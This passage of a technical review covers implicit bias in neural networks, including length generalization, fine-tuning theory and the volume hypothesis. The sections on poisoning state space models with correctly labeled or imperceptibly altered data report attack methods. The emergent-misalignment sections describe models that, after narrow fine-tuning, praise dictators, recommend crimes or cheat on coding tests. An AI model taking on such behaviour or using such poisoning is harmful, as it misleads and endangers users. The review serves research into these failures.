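CA^jB = Σ pᵢλᵢ^j,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and no pᵢ is negative. After rescaling so that the pᵢ add up to 1, the coefficients are the moments of a random number that equals λᵢ with probability pᵢ: its mean, its mean square and so on. An exact fit at length k matches the first k − 1 moments. A known theorem says that 2m moments identify a random number with only m possible values, so the student's later moments must match too.

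Suppose a teacher has a single state number that halves at every step, so its coefficients are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Training at length 2 fixes only the first two coefficients. A student with eigenvalues 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, matches those two, but all its later coefficients are 0.5. Training at length 3 also fixes the mean square of the eigenvalues at 0.25. This equals the square of their mean, so their variance is zero and the only possible eigenvalue is 0.5.

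Training doesn't have to start with B = Cᵀ exactly. If B and C start at tiny random values, the difference B − Cᵀ shrinks exponentially while the sum B + Cᵀ grows at the same rate. For students whose state has more than 20 numbers, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that gradient flow then passes through a nearly balanced point with probability at least 75%.

They also proved a version for approximate fits, but the proof requires an extremely small loss, of order ε^{4m(q−1)}, to keep the first q coefficients within ε. With m = 1, q = 11 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁻⁴⁰, ignoring constants.

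Experiments needed far less. With five state numbers in the teacher and 40 in the student, the error on later coefficients was low once the training length exceeded 10, as the theorem predicts. The threshold of 2m also held for a teacher that repeats its input after a delay of ten steps, with Adam and without the symmetry conditions. So low-dimensional states can carry long memories, although earlier theory had suggested a bias towards short ones. When a GRU student learned from a GRU teacher with ten state numbers, the threshold was about 40 instead of 20, which the theory doesn't explain.

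### Correctly labeled sequences that break the bias

These theorems assume unlimited data. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, showed that with finite data, adding a few sequences to the training set can ruin extrapolation even if the teacher labels them correctly. A structured state space model is a linear recurrent network whose matrix A has a fixed form, usually diagonal. These models are components of several alternatives to the Transformer, including Mamba.

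Let aⱼ be the diagonal entries of A, and bⱼ and cⱼ the entries of B and C. Under gradient flow on sequences of length k,

daⱼ/dt = bⱼcⱼ·(γ₀ + γ₁aⱼ + γ₂aⱼ² + … + γ_{k−2}aⱼ^{k−2}).

γ_l is proportional to the average, over the training sequences, of the current error times the element l + 1 places before the last. γ₀ depends on the next-to-last element because that element passes through A only once before the output. Its effect on the output is therefore linear in aⱼ, and the gradient of that effect doesn't depend on aⱼ.

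If the next-to-last elements of the training sequences are small, γ₀ is negligible. Entries that start near zero then grow at rates that depend on their size, and the largest outgrow the rest, as in the greedy rank growth of matrix factorization. If a training sequence has a large next-to-last element, γ₀ can increase many entries at once, and the state then generally doesn't stay low-dimensional.

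The main theorem fixes B and C at all ones and uses a teacher whose coefficients after the first are all 1. The student's corresponding coefficients are Σaⱼ, Σaⱼ², Σaⱼ³, …, so it extrapolates only if one aⱼ is near 1 and the rest are near 0. Suppose there are eight units and the only training sequence is a 1 followed by six zeros. Fitting it requires Σaⱼ⁶ = 1. During training, each aⱼ grows at a rate proportional to aⱼ⁵, so if they all start small enough, the largest approaches 1 and the others stay near 0, even if it was only slightly larger at the start.

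Adding a training sequence whose only nonzero element is a 1 in the next-to-last place requires Σaⱼ = 1. All eight entries first rise together until their sum is about 1. If the two largest entries started almost equal, they can both end near 0.89, with the other six near −0.13. These values satisfy both conditions, but the coefficient for an input from two steps ago is 1.69 instead of 1, and the coefficient for an input from 20 steps ago is 0.20 instead of 1.

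Slutzky and colleagues proved that for every odd sequence length of 7 or more and any number of units from eight up, there are starting points from which training on the first sequence alone leads to good extrapolation, but adding the second prevents it. This set of starting points may be small. The error that the theorem guarantees when the second sequence is added is also small, about 0.001 for length 7 and eight units.

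Their experiments found larger effects. The errors below are averages over four seeds, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1:

| Setting | Without special sequences | With special sequences |
|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 0.0013 | 0.050 |
| More sequences, with B and C also trained | 0.19 | 16.6 |
| Followed by a nonlinear network | 0.0016 | 0.055 |

The special sequences had relatively large last elements. They increased the error at least 30-fold in every setting, but the student did worse than a model that always predicts zero only in the second setting.

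The group also altered CIFAR-10 images imperceptibly and trained S4, a network built on state space models, on 45,000 ordinary images plus the altered ones. Accuracy on ten chosen test images fell from 70% to 10% with 500 altered images, and from 90% to 0% with 5,000. This experiment doesn't test longer sequences, and it is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the researchers optimized the alterations against those test images and other patterns of noise can also have this effect.

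The theorem poses a problem for explanations based on a fixed complexity measure. If training always selected the least complex exact fit, and that fit agreed with the teacher, adding correctly labeled examples would not change which fit it selected, because that fit would still match the data and the new examples could only rule out other fits.

### Short programs for Transformers

A Transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers and has no state that it updates at each step. It therefore extends to longer sequences only if the same layers can solve the task at every length. Zhou and colleagues used the program-length measure from the previous section to predict when this happens.

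A line of a RASP-L program can apply a function at every position separately or, for each position, select earlier positions by comparing values and combine the values there. Programs can't contain loops, and numbers are limited to small integers. Only simple operations on positions are allowed, so a program can move one place forward but can't halve a position number.

The conjecture is that a Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single Transformer can solve the task at all lengths, a short RASP-L program can express the solution, and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs. The parenthesis strings in the opening section show why the last condition matters, since the simpler counting rule fit them as well as the nesting rule did.

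Copying a string of distinct symbols meets the conditions. The program finds the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and outputs the symbol that followed it. If symbols repeat, there are several earlier occurrences, and choosing the right one takes position arithmetic. The experiments agreed with this distinction:

| Task | Short program known | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
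| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Near-perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copying distinct symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition and parity | No | No better than chance at five or more symbols beyond training |

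The range of training lengths mattered too. Counting did not extend at all when every training sequence had the same length.

Changes to the task format are a stronger test, because the conjecture predicts their effect in advance. For addition, Zhou and colleagues marked matching digits with the same letter and wrote the answer from its last digit to its first, so that each carry depended on the digit just written. After training on more than 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Networks given the marks but the usual digit order failed on such sums unless the training data included many long carries. For parity, the Transformer wrote the running parity after each 1, and all runs trained up to length 40 were then perfect at length 50. On the most-frequent-symbol task, intermediate steps that were hard to express in RASP-L worsened performance.

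The conjecture doesn't predict how much longer the inputs can get before a solution fails, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It suggests that large, randomly initialized Transformers mix many computations chaotically until one is useful enough for training to strengthen. Changing the architecture can change which tasks generalize to longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) supplies the missing loop by adapting the number of computation steps to the problem, and reports better results than its baselines on longer inputs.

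### An idealized learner in place of training

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture in which an idealized learner replaces gradient descent. For each n, the learner considers the Transformers with room for n positions that match the target on every input up to length n/2, and selects one that nearly minimizes a complexity measure. The measure adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the sizes of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends only on position.

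If a single idealized Transformer computes the target at every length and uses position only through patterns that repeat with a fixed period and relations between nearby positions, then the learner's choices are correct up to length n once n is large enough. This is because bounded complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and each wrong one makes an error at some finite length. Once training covers those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

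The theorem therefore assumes the outcome of training. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization tends to keep attention between distant positions small in wide networks, but they leave the dynamics of gradient descent to future work. The theorems about recurrent networks do analyze training by gradient descent or gradient flow, although those of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues assume that it reaches a good fit. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Wang and colleagues that one-layer Transformers trained by gradient descent generalize to longer inputs, but the proof covers only a task of selecting a few symbols.

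Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a programming language, to determine which targets qualify. Its programs count the positions that satisfy a condition and compare the counts. They can check whether a string has more a's than b's and whether its parentheses are correctly nested, but they can't compute parity, which the min-degree interpolator also gets wrong on longer strings.

The theorem also does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. The idealized Transformer can pass only about log N bits from the first half of a sequence of length 2N to the second. That is enough for a count up to N, but copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires passing all N bits.

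### Tests with and without position encodings

If every training input starts at position 1, absolute position embeddings get no training at positions beyond the longest input. Huang and colleagues avoided this by starting each input at a random position, and Zhou and colleagues also shifted their training inputs.

Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them at lengths 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that the other four have none. The Transformers with position encodings handled the longer strings in the 13 languages but failed on languages without a program. For example, they failed to decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b, which is easy for a recurrent network because it only has to store that symbol.

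Networks without position encodings also succeeded when a program needed no information about position. Recognizing strings that consist only of an even number of a's requires a positional pattern with period 2, so the theory guarantees success on that task only with encodings. Results on eight algorithmic tasks fit the predictions as well.

The researchers chose the training settings by searching for ones that worked up to length 100, so a model from a typical training run may not work up to length 150, as some of theirs did.

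### How long the training sequences must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success beyond some training length but doesn't give that length. Izzo and colleagues derived the first bounds on it for Transformers by replacing each long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect. For example, if a layer averages over all symbols, 6,000 a's and 4,000 b's give the same average as six a's and four b's. Two Transformers that agree on all short inputs must then nearly agree on long ones.

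For one layer with p bits of precision, agreement within ε up to length N guarantees agreement to the same order at every length if N is of order

max(2^{p/γ}, L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²).

Here γ is the smallest gap between attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position encodings, S is the number of different symbols and τ is the range of the local position effects. Doubling S multiplies the second term by 64. The formula gives an upper bound, so the necessary length may be much smaller.

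No computable bound of this kind covers all C-RASP programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Such a program can check whether the numbers of different symbols in a string solve a system of whole-number equations. It gives the same outputs as a program that rejects every string, except on strings long enough to encode a solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists.

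With fixed numerical precision, there is a bound on the training length needed to generalize to longer sequences. A length exponential in the program size is always sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly, and they don't model gradient descent. They argue that learning from limited data with gradient descent can only be harder. But the bound is for the worst case over all programs of a given size, so it doesn't rule out success on a particular task with much shorter training sequences.

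Parity restricted to strings with at most k a's appears to be a counterexample to the C-RASP account. A C-RASP program exists for every k, yet Transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even for k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this failure to the number of examples needed. They reduced the known bound on that number from doubly to singly exponential in the program size by using strings with short descriptions, such as a thousand a's followed by one b.

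The program for restricted parity grows polynomially with k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. A program that only checks whether a string has more than k a's grows with log k, so a number of examples polynomial in k is enough. In experiments, models generalized to longer strings much better on this task than on restricted parity. The bound makes this difference plausible, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that restricted parity needs exponentially many examples.

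More examples can't always replace longer ones. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20 digits. Models trained on 30 digits did generalize to 60, and beyond some point more data made little difference. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds that depend on both the number and the length of the training sequences. According to the paper, length determines which behaviors can appear in the data, and the number of sequences determines how reliably the model learns them. For the same total number of symbols, a few long sequences can therefore be better than many short ones.

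## Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

Developers pretrain most practical models on a large general dataset and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights instead of zero or random ones, so the pretrained weights help determine which exact fit it reaches.

For a linear model, gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest its starting weights. Suppose the true weights are (3, 1), pretraining gave (2.9, 0.8), and the only fine-tuning example is again (1, 2) with label 5. The pretrained model predicts 4.5, so fine-tuning adds 0.1·(1, 2) and reaches the true weights. The prediction of 5 at (2, −1) comes entirely from pretraining, whereas training from zero gave 0 there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to linear networks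 of any depth.

### Features that change only where there are data

Adapting a pretrained network to a new task usually requires a new output layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this case in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using the two-layer linear model f(x) = v·(Bx). The pretrained matrix B turns the d input coordinates into k features, and the new output layer v starts at zero or at random values. Linear probing trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both v and B.

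As with the controller earlier, each gradient step changes B only by multiples of v·xᵀ for training inputs x, so Bu stays the same if u is perpendicular to every training input. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data but not the features of these perpendicular inputs. The output layer adapts to the changed features and no longer matches the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

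Suppose that the true weights are (3, 4) and pretraining has found the single feature 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which the model multiplies by a scalar v. The model is correct on every input when v = 5. The fine-tuning example is (1, 0) with label 3. Linear probing trains only v and sets it to 5, which recovers the true weights. Under full fine-tuning from v = 0, gradient flow increases both v and the feature's first entry until they reach about 1.68 and 1.78. Their product is 3, so the model fits the example. The feature's second entry is still 0.8, so the overall weight on x₂ is 1.34 instead of 4. This weight rises from 0 to 1.34 throughout training, so stopping early would leave it further from 4.

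Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds at every moment of full fine-tuning when the training inputs leave more than k directions uncovered:

√(test error) ≥ √σ · [(cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε].

Here w* is the true weight vector, σ is the smallest mean square of the test inputs in any direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the uncovered directions. The error in the pretrained features is at most ε, and φ grows with the mismatch between the starting output layer and the correct one. The example meets the conditions if we add a third input coordinate that has no effect. With σ = 1, the bound is 0.56, and the actual value at the end of training is 2.66.

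### Training the output layer first

The bound depends on a poor starting output layer, which suggests the remedy of training the output layer alone first and then training the whole model. In the example, the first stage already gives zero error, so the second stage changes nothing.

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on image classifiers, mostly pretrained ResNet-50 networks. The average accuracies over six ordinary test sets and ten shifted ones were:

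| Method | Ordinary test sets | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest when the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and linear probing 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely imitates the training data, with 92.3% against 82.7%. It also did better on a shifted set of animal photographs when the pretrained features were worse. Using the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate didn't close the average gap between the two methods.

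The direct evidence for feature distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. On the animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of ordinary images moved farther, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas the features of inputs in truly missing directions would not move at all. Two-stage training moved the features of both sets of images by about 0.001.

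### Pretraining sets the cost of each feature

In the two-layer example, full fine-tuning starts from the zero function, yet the pretrained feature still affects the result. Diagonal linear networks make this effect exact. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, considered a network pretrained from infinitesimal weights. They then reset its second layer to a constant γ and balanced the positive and negative parts so that fine-tuning started from the zero function. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, its weights β minimize

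Σ sᵢ·q(2βᵢ/sᵢ), with sᵢ = |pᵢ| + γ²,

where pᵢ is the pretrained weight on input i and q is the function that Woodworth and colleagues found for training from scratch. Pretraining thus gives every input its own initialization scale.

When the training example is (1, 2) with label 5 and γ = 0.01, the final weights without pretraining are about (0.01, 2.49), close to the ℓ1 solution. If pretraining gave the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the final weights are about (4.99, 0.005). Their Euclidean length is 4.99, while the shortest exact fit, (1, 2), has length 2.24. Fine-tuning still minimizes a measure of size, but after pretraining that measure penalizes weight on the first input only lightly.

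This influence almost disappears when γ = 10 instead of 0.01. The same pretrained network then ends at about (1.01, 2.00), almost the ordinary ℓ2 solution. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to other starting scales. It shows that large initial weights before pretraining also remove the influence, as does a first layer that starts very small relative to the second. It also proves that the more strongly the penalty favors features from pretraining, the less it can favor using only a few of them.

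Anguita and colleagues then pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random pairs. Networks whose early layers had relatively small weights before pretraining generalized better after fine-tuning. The theory predicts that the initial scale matters, but the experiment didn't control how many features the two tasks shared.

No comparable formula exists for large nonlinear networks. Lippl and Lindsey say that beyond shallow linear models, the rule that fine-tuning changes the weights as little as possible is only a useful heuristic. Even in the two-layer example above, the exact fit with the smallest parameter change has a weight of 1.26 on x₂, while gradient flow reaches 1.34.

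### Narrow data with a broad solution

At least two rules fit a dataset of bad medical advice. One is to give bad advice only about medicine, and the other is to give bad advice about everything. Both produce bad advice on every training question, but only the second does so on questions about cooking or money.

Language models sometimes learn something like the broad rule. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original result, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same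 code as material for a security course.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the broad solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. This would fit the nearest-fit rule if the broad solution needs a smaller change to the pretrained weights.

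That explanation is incomplete, as a model with two weights shows. Let a be the weight on a feature for bad advice in general, and b the weight on a feature for bad medical advice. Every training question is about medicine, so both features equal 1 and the data require only that a + b = 1. On other topics, the medical feature is 0, so the output is a. Suppose fine-tuning minimizes a²/s + b²/r, where s and r are the strengths of the general and medical features after pretraining. The solution is a = s/(s + r), which is 0.9 if the general feature is nine times as strong as the medical one, 0.5 if they are equally strong, and 0.1 if the medical feature is nine times as strong. Training selects the solution with the smallest penalty in all three cases, so a preference for small changes predicts a broad solution only if pretraining has made the general feature stronger than the medical one.

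### Regularization, schedules and layers

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether standard ways of limiting the weights also limit the spread of a behavior. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, p_in, and in another domain, p_out. Across models and settings, the two rates approximately followed

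Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each pair of domains has its own α and β. A smaller slope β means that strengthening the behavior in its own domain strengthens it less elsewhere.

In the largest model, changing the weight decay or replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a low-rank addition to each weight matrix, altered the slope by at most 0.13. These changes mostly moved models along the same line, so they reduced the spread by weakening the behavior everywhere.

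The result shows that a stronger general-purpose penalty isn't enough to select a narrow solution, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on norms. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, and training without it may already favor a small change. The models were also trained with a variant of Adam, for which Euclidean distance may be the wrong measure.

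The choice of layers mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If both lines passed through 50% in both domains, raising the unsafe rate in medicine to 84% would raise the rate in do-it-yourself advice to 74% when training the first three layers and 64% when training the last three. In the largest model, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than full fine-tuning for all ten pairs of domains. But excessive agreement with the user, the other behavior they tested, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

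Training only late layers kept the new behavior closer to its training domain here, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that training only the last layer helped the new task carry over to shifted inputs. Feature distortion therefore doesn't explain the effect of depth in language models, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't identify the cause.

Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a narrow solution either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports results for 29 schedules used to fine-tune a model on risky financial advice. None combined clearly better behavior on other topics with a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach, although the search covered only one model and one dataset.

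### A penalty that selects the narrow solution

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, showed that a more specific penalty can keep a behavior narrow. They varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, and kept the topics the same. They taught a model one behavior under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and tested it under that prompt and many others. The penalty was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs when there was no system prompt. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

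| Behavior | Penalty | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | None | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Mentioning goblins | KL | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Cheating on coding tests | None | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Cheating on coding tests | KL | 74.2% | 10.7% |

The narrow solution was therefore available all along, and the model learned the behavior under the training prompt at least as well with the penalty as without it. Results were similar for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty resembles adding training examples from other topics to the two-weight model, which would force *a* towards zero.

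Zhao and colleagues also changed the starting point while keeping the later training data the same. After training on cheating data with a prompt that asked for a playful mentor, the model cheated 18.5 points more often under that prompt than under others. In another run, they first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under this prompt as it would with no prompt. Training on the same cheating data then produced a gap of −0.1 points, so the cheating spread fully to other prompts. The starting point can thus determine how broadly a model generalizes from later data, though the experiment didn't measure the norm of either solution.

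### What the pretrained model already represents

One explanation for the broad solution is that language models already represent different kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the representation of a reckless one. Nadaf looked for such a representation in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers, preceded by prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in internal activity between the reckless and cautious versions had similar directions across four unrelated topics.

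Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. However, removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. The experiment shows that this model's fine-tuning depends on these directions, but it doesn't show that the model finds a narrow solution without them.

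Nadaf also tested whether the broad solution might be easy to reach because the pretraining loss is unusually flat along the corresponding directions in weight space. The loss was about seven times as curved along those directions as along random ones, which is evidence against that version of the explanation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a general evil persona explains emergent misalignment. They measured the distance from each test prompt to the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, closer prompts generally produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed the original models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation with distance. The fine-tuned models' dependence on similarity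 resembles the kernel formula for very wide networks.

The correlation is partly a product of the method, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result. Their other experiments don't depend on these choices. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same. In one model fine-tuned on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

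Both accounts can be partly right. A pretrained model may have a general feature for recklessness that different datasets activate to different degrees, along with features specific to each dataset's topic and format. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation between questions in its alignment scores after fine-tuning. The remaining variation depends on other things, including the fine-tuning data.

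### Late onset and unstable measurements

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that broad misalignment comes from training for too long. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds they tried. In the runs where it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In one run, that checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps.

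This counts somewhat against the view that the broad solution is the easiest to reach, since an easy solution should appear early. But a checkpoint may still have an effect too small to be statistically significant. Nadaf found that the first optimizer step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the security-course version. Early stopping also worked less well for medical data, where it avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

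Measurements of emergent misalignment are sensitive to small choices. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changed the result. Even the contrast that originally defined emergent misalignment, between training on insecure code and training on a security-course version of it, may not appear. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf studied, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases, and training on the security-course version in 4.5–8.0%.

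## Whether gradient descent or the architecture does the selecting

In most of the explanations so far, the optimizer and its starting point determine which exact fit a network reaches. The volume hypothesis is that the architecture does the selecting instead. Among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that predict well would take up far more volume than those that don't, so almost any search that reaches an exact fit would reach a good one. Bad exact fits do exist, such as those with huge outputs despite layer normalization, but they may be rare, so their existence doesn't refute the hypothesis.

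To test whether gradient descent or the architecture selects the solution, researchers replace gradient descent with guess and check. They draw parameters at random until a draw fits the training data exactly. The result is a random sample from all the exact fits.

### Random parameters favour some functions

A single unit with two input bits shows how an architecture can make some functions more likely than others before any training. Each bit is 1 or −1, the output is the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the three parameters come from a standard normal distribution. The unit can produce 14 of the 16 functions of two bits. Six of these are constant or depend on only one bit, and each appears in 10.8% of draws. The other eight, such as AND and OR, depend on both bits, and each appears in 4.4%.

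If the training inputs are instead (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with labels 1, 1 and −1, and (−1, −1) is withheld, two of the functions fit. One outputs x₁, which is −1 on the withheld input. The other outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = −1, which gives 1 on the withheld input. Guess and check ends at the first function 71% of the time. Gradient descent on the logistic loss always ends at the first function, because the maximum-margin solution is w = (1, 0) with b = 0. Here the architecture is already biased toward the function that depends on fewer bits, and gradient descent strengthens that bias.

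Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) found a similar preference in larger networks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the 2019 paper found that the probability of random parameters producing a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. Mingard and colleagues (2021) then argued that SGD behaves much like random sampling from the exact fits. Pakman and colleagues say this argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and doesn't directly apply to practical networks.

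### Exact fits found without gradients

Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with guess and check and other gradient-free searches, and found that they generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes, however, that the tasks were very simple. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the finding also holds with a different loss but disappears with an architecture designed as an "unbiased learner". Low training loss therefore isn't enough for generalization, and the architecture's bias also matters.

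Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reached a different conclusion, arguing that the initialization and loss scaling had distorted the earlier comparison. In their experiments, widening networks improved the fits found by SGD but not those found by random guessing, so they attributed the improvement to SGD. Deepening networks harmed both kinds of fit similarly, which they attributed to the architecture. The experiments used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed rises steeply with more data.

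Pakman and colleagues reached 600 training images by estimating how many parameter settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The strength of the steering needed to visit all combinations equally reveals how common each one is. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to 1 or −1. For the smallest network, the test accuracies were:

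| Training images | Digits, typical random fit | Digits, gradient training | Clothing, typical random fit | Clothing, gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in percentage points shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, and they conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce. The ratio of errors didn't shrink consistently. On clothing, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. On digits, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The gradient training used Adam, so the comparison doesn't isolate plain gradient descent.

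Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate similar densities for larger datasets. According to Pakman and colleagues, typical networks with a low training loss often did as well as or better than networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, however, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

### Why a small teacher helps

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that random exact fits predict well if a much narrower teacher network generates the labels. The argument compares two volumes. Suppose that a random draw of the parameters computes the teacher's function with probability p. Such a draw always fits the data. A draw with an error above ε on new inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that a random exact fit has an error above ε is therefore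 at most

e^(−εn)/p.

This falls below δ once n exceeds [log(1/p) + log(1/δ)]/ε. For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = δ = 0.01, about 23,500 examples are enough, whatever the number of parameters.

A narrow teacher makes p much larger than you would expect from the parameter count. Suppose the student has 1,000 units per layer and the teacher has 10. If the biases switch off the other 990 units, the weights leaving those units have no effect, so they can take any value. Besides the biases, only the weights leaving the 10 active units matter, and these are 1% of the weights between hidden layers.

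The original theorem requires discrete weights, because exact copies of the teacher have zero volume when weights are continuous. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction by letting every weight that matters vary within a small interval. For a ReLU student of width W and depth D and a teacher of width w and depth d, they bound the probability that a prediction misses the target by more than a fixed tolerance. The bound is of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. It grows more slowly than the parameter count, which is of order W²D, but still grows with the student's width and depth.

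Madhow and Wang also allow m wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. This adds a term of order Wmd/n. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the term reaches 1 at a width of 100, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. All these bounds apply to randomly drawn networks, so applying them to a trained network requires a further argument that training resembles random sampling.

### When typical exact fits are poor

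The small-teacher theorems require many examples relative to the teacher's size. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied linear classifiers with few examples per input dimension, where the teacher has as many weights as the student. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the exact fits have nearly the same error, but gradient descent finds one of the rare fits with lower error.

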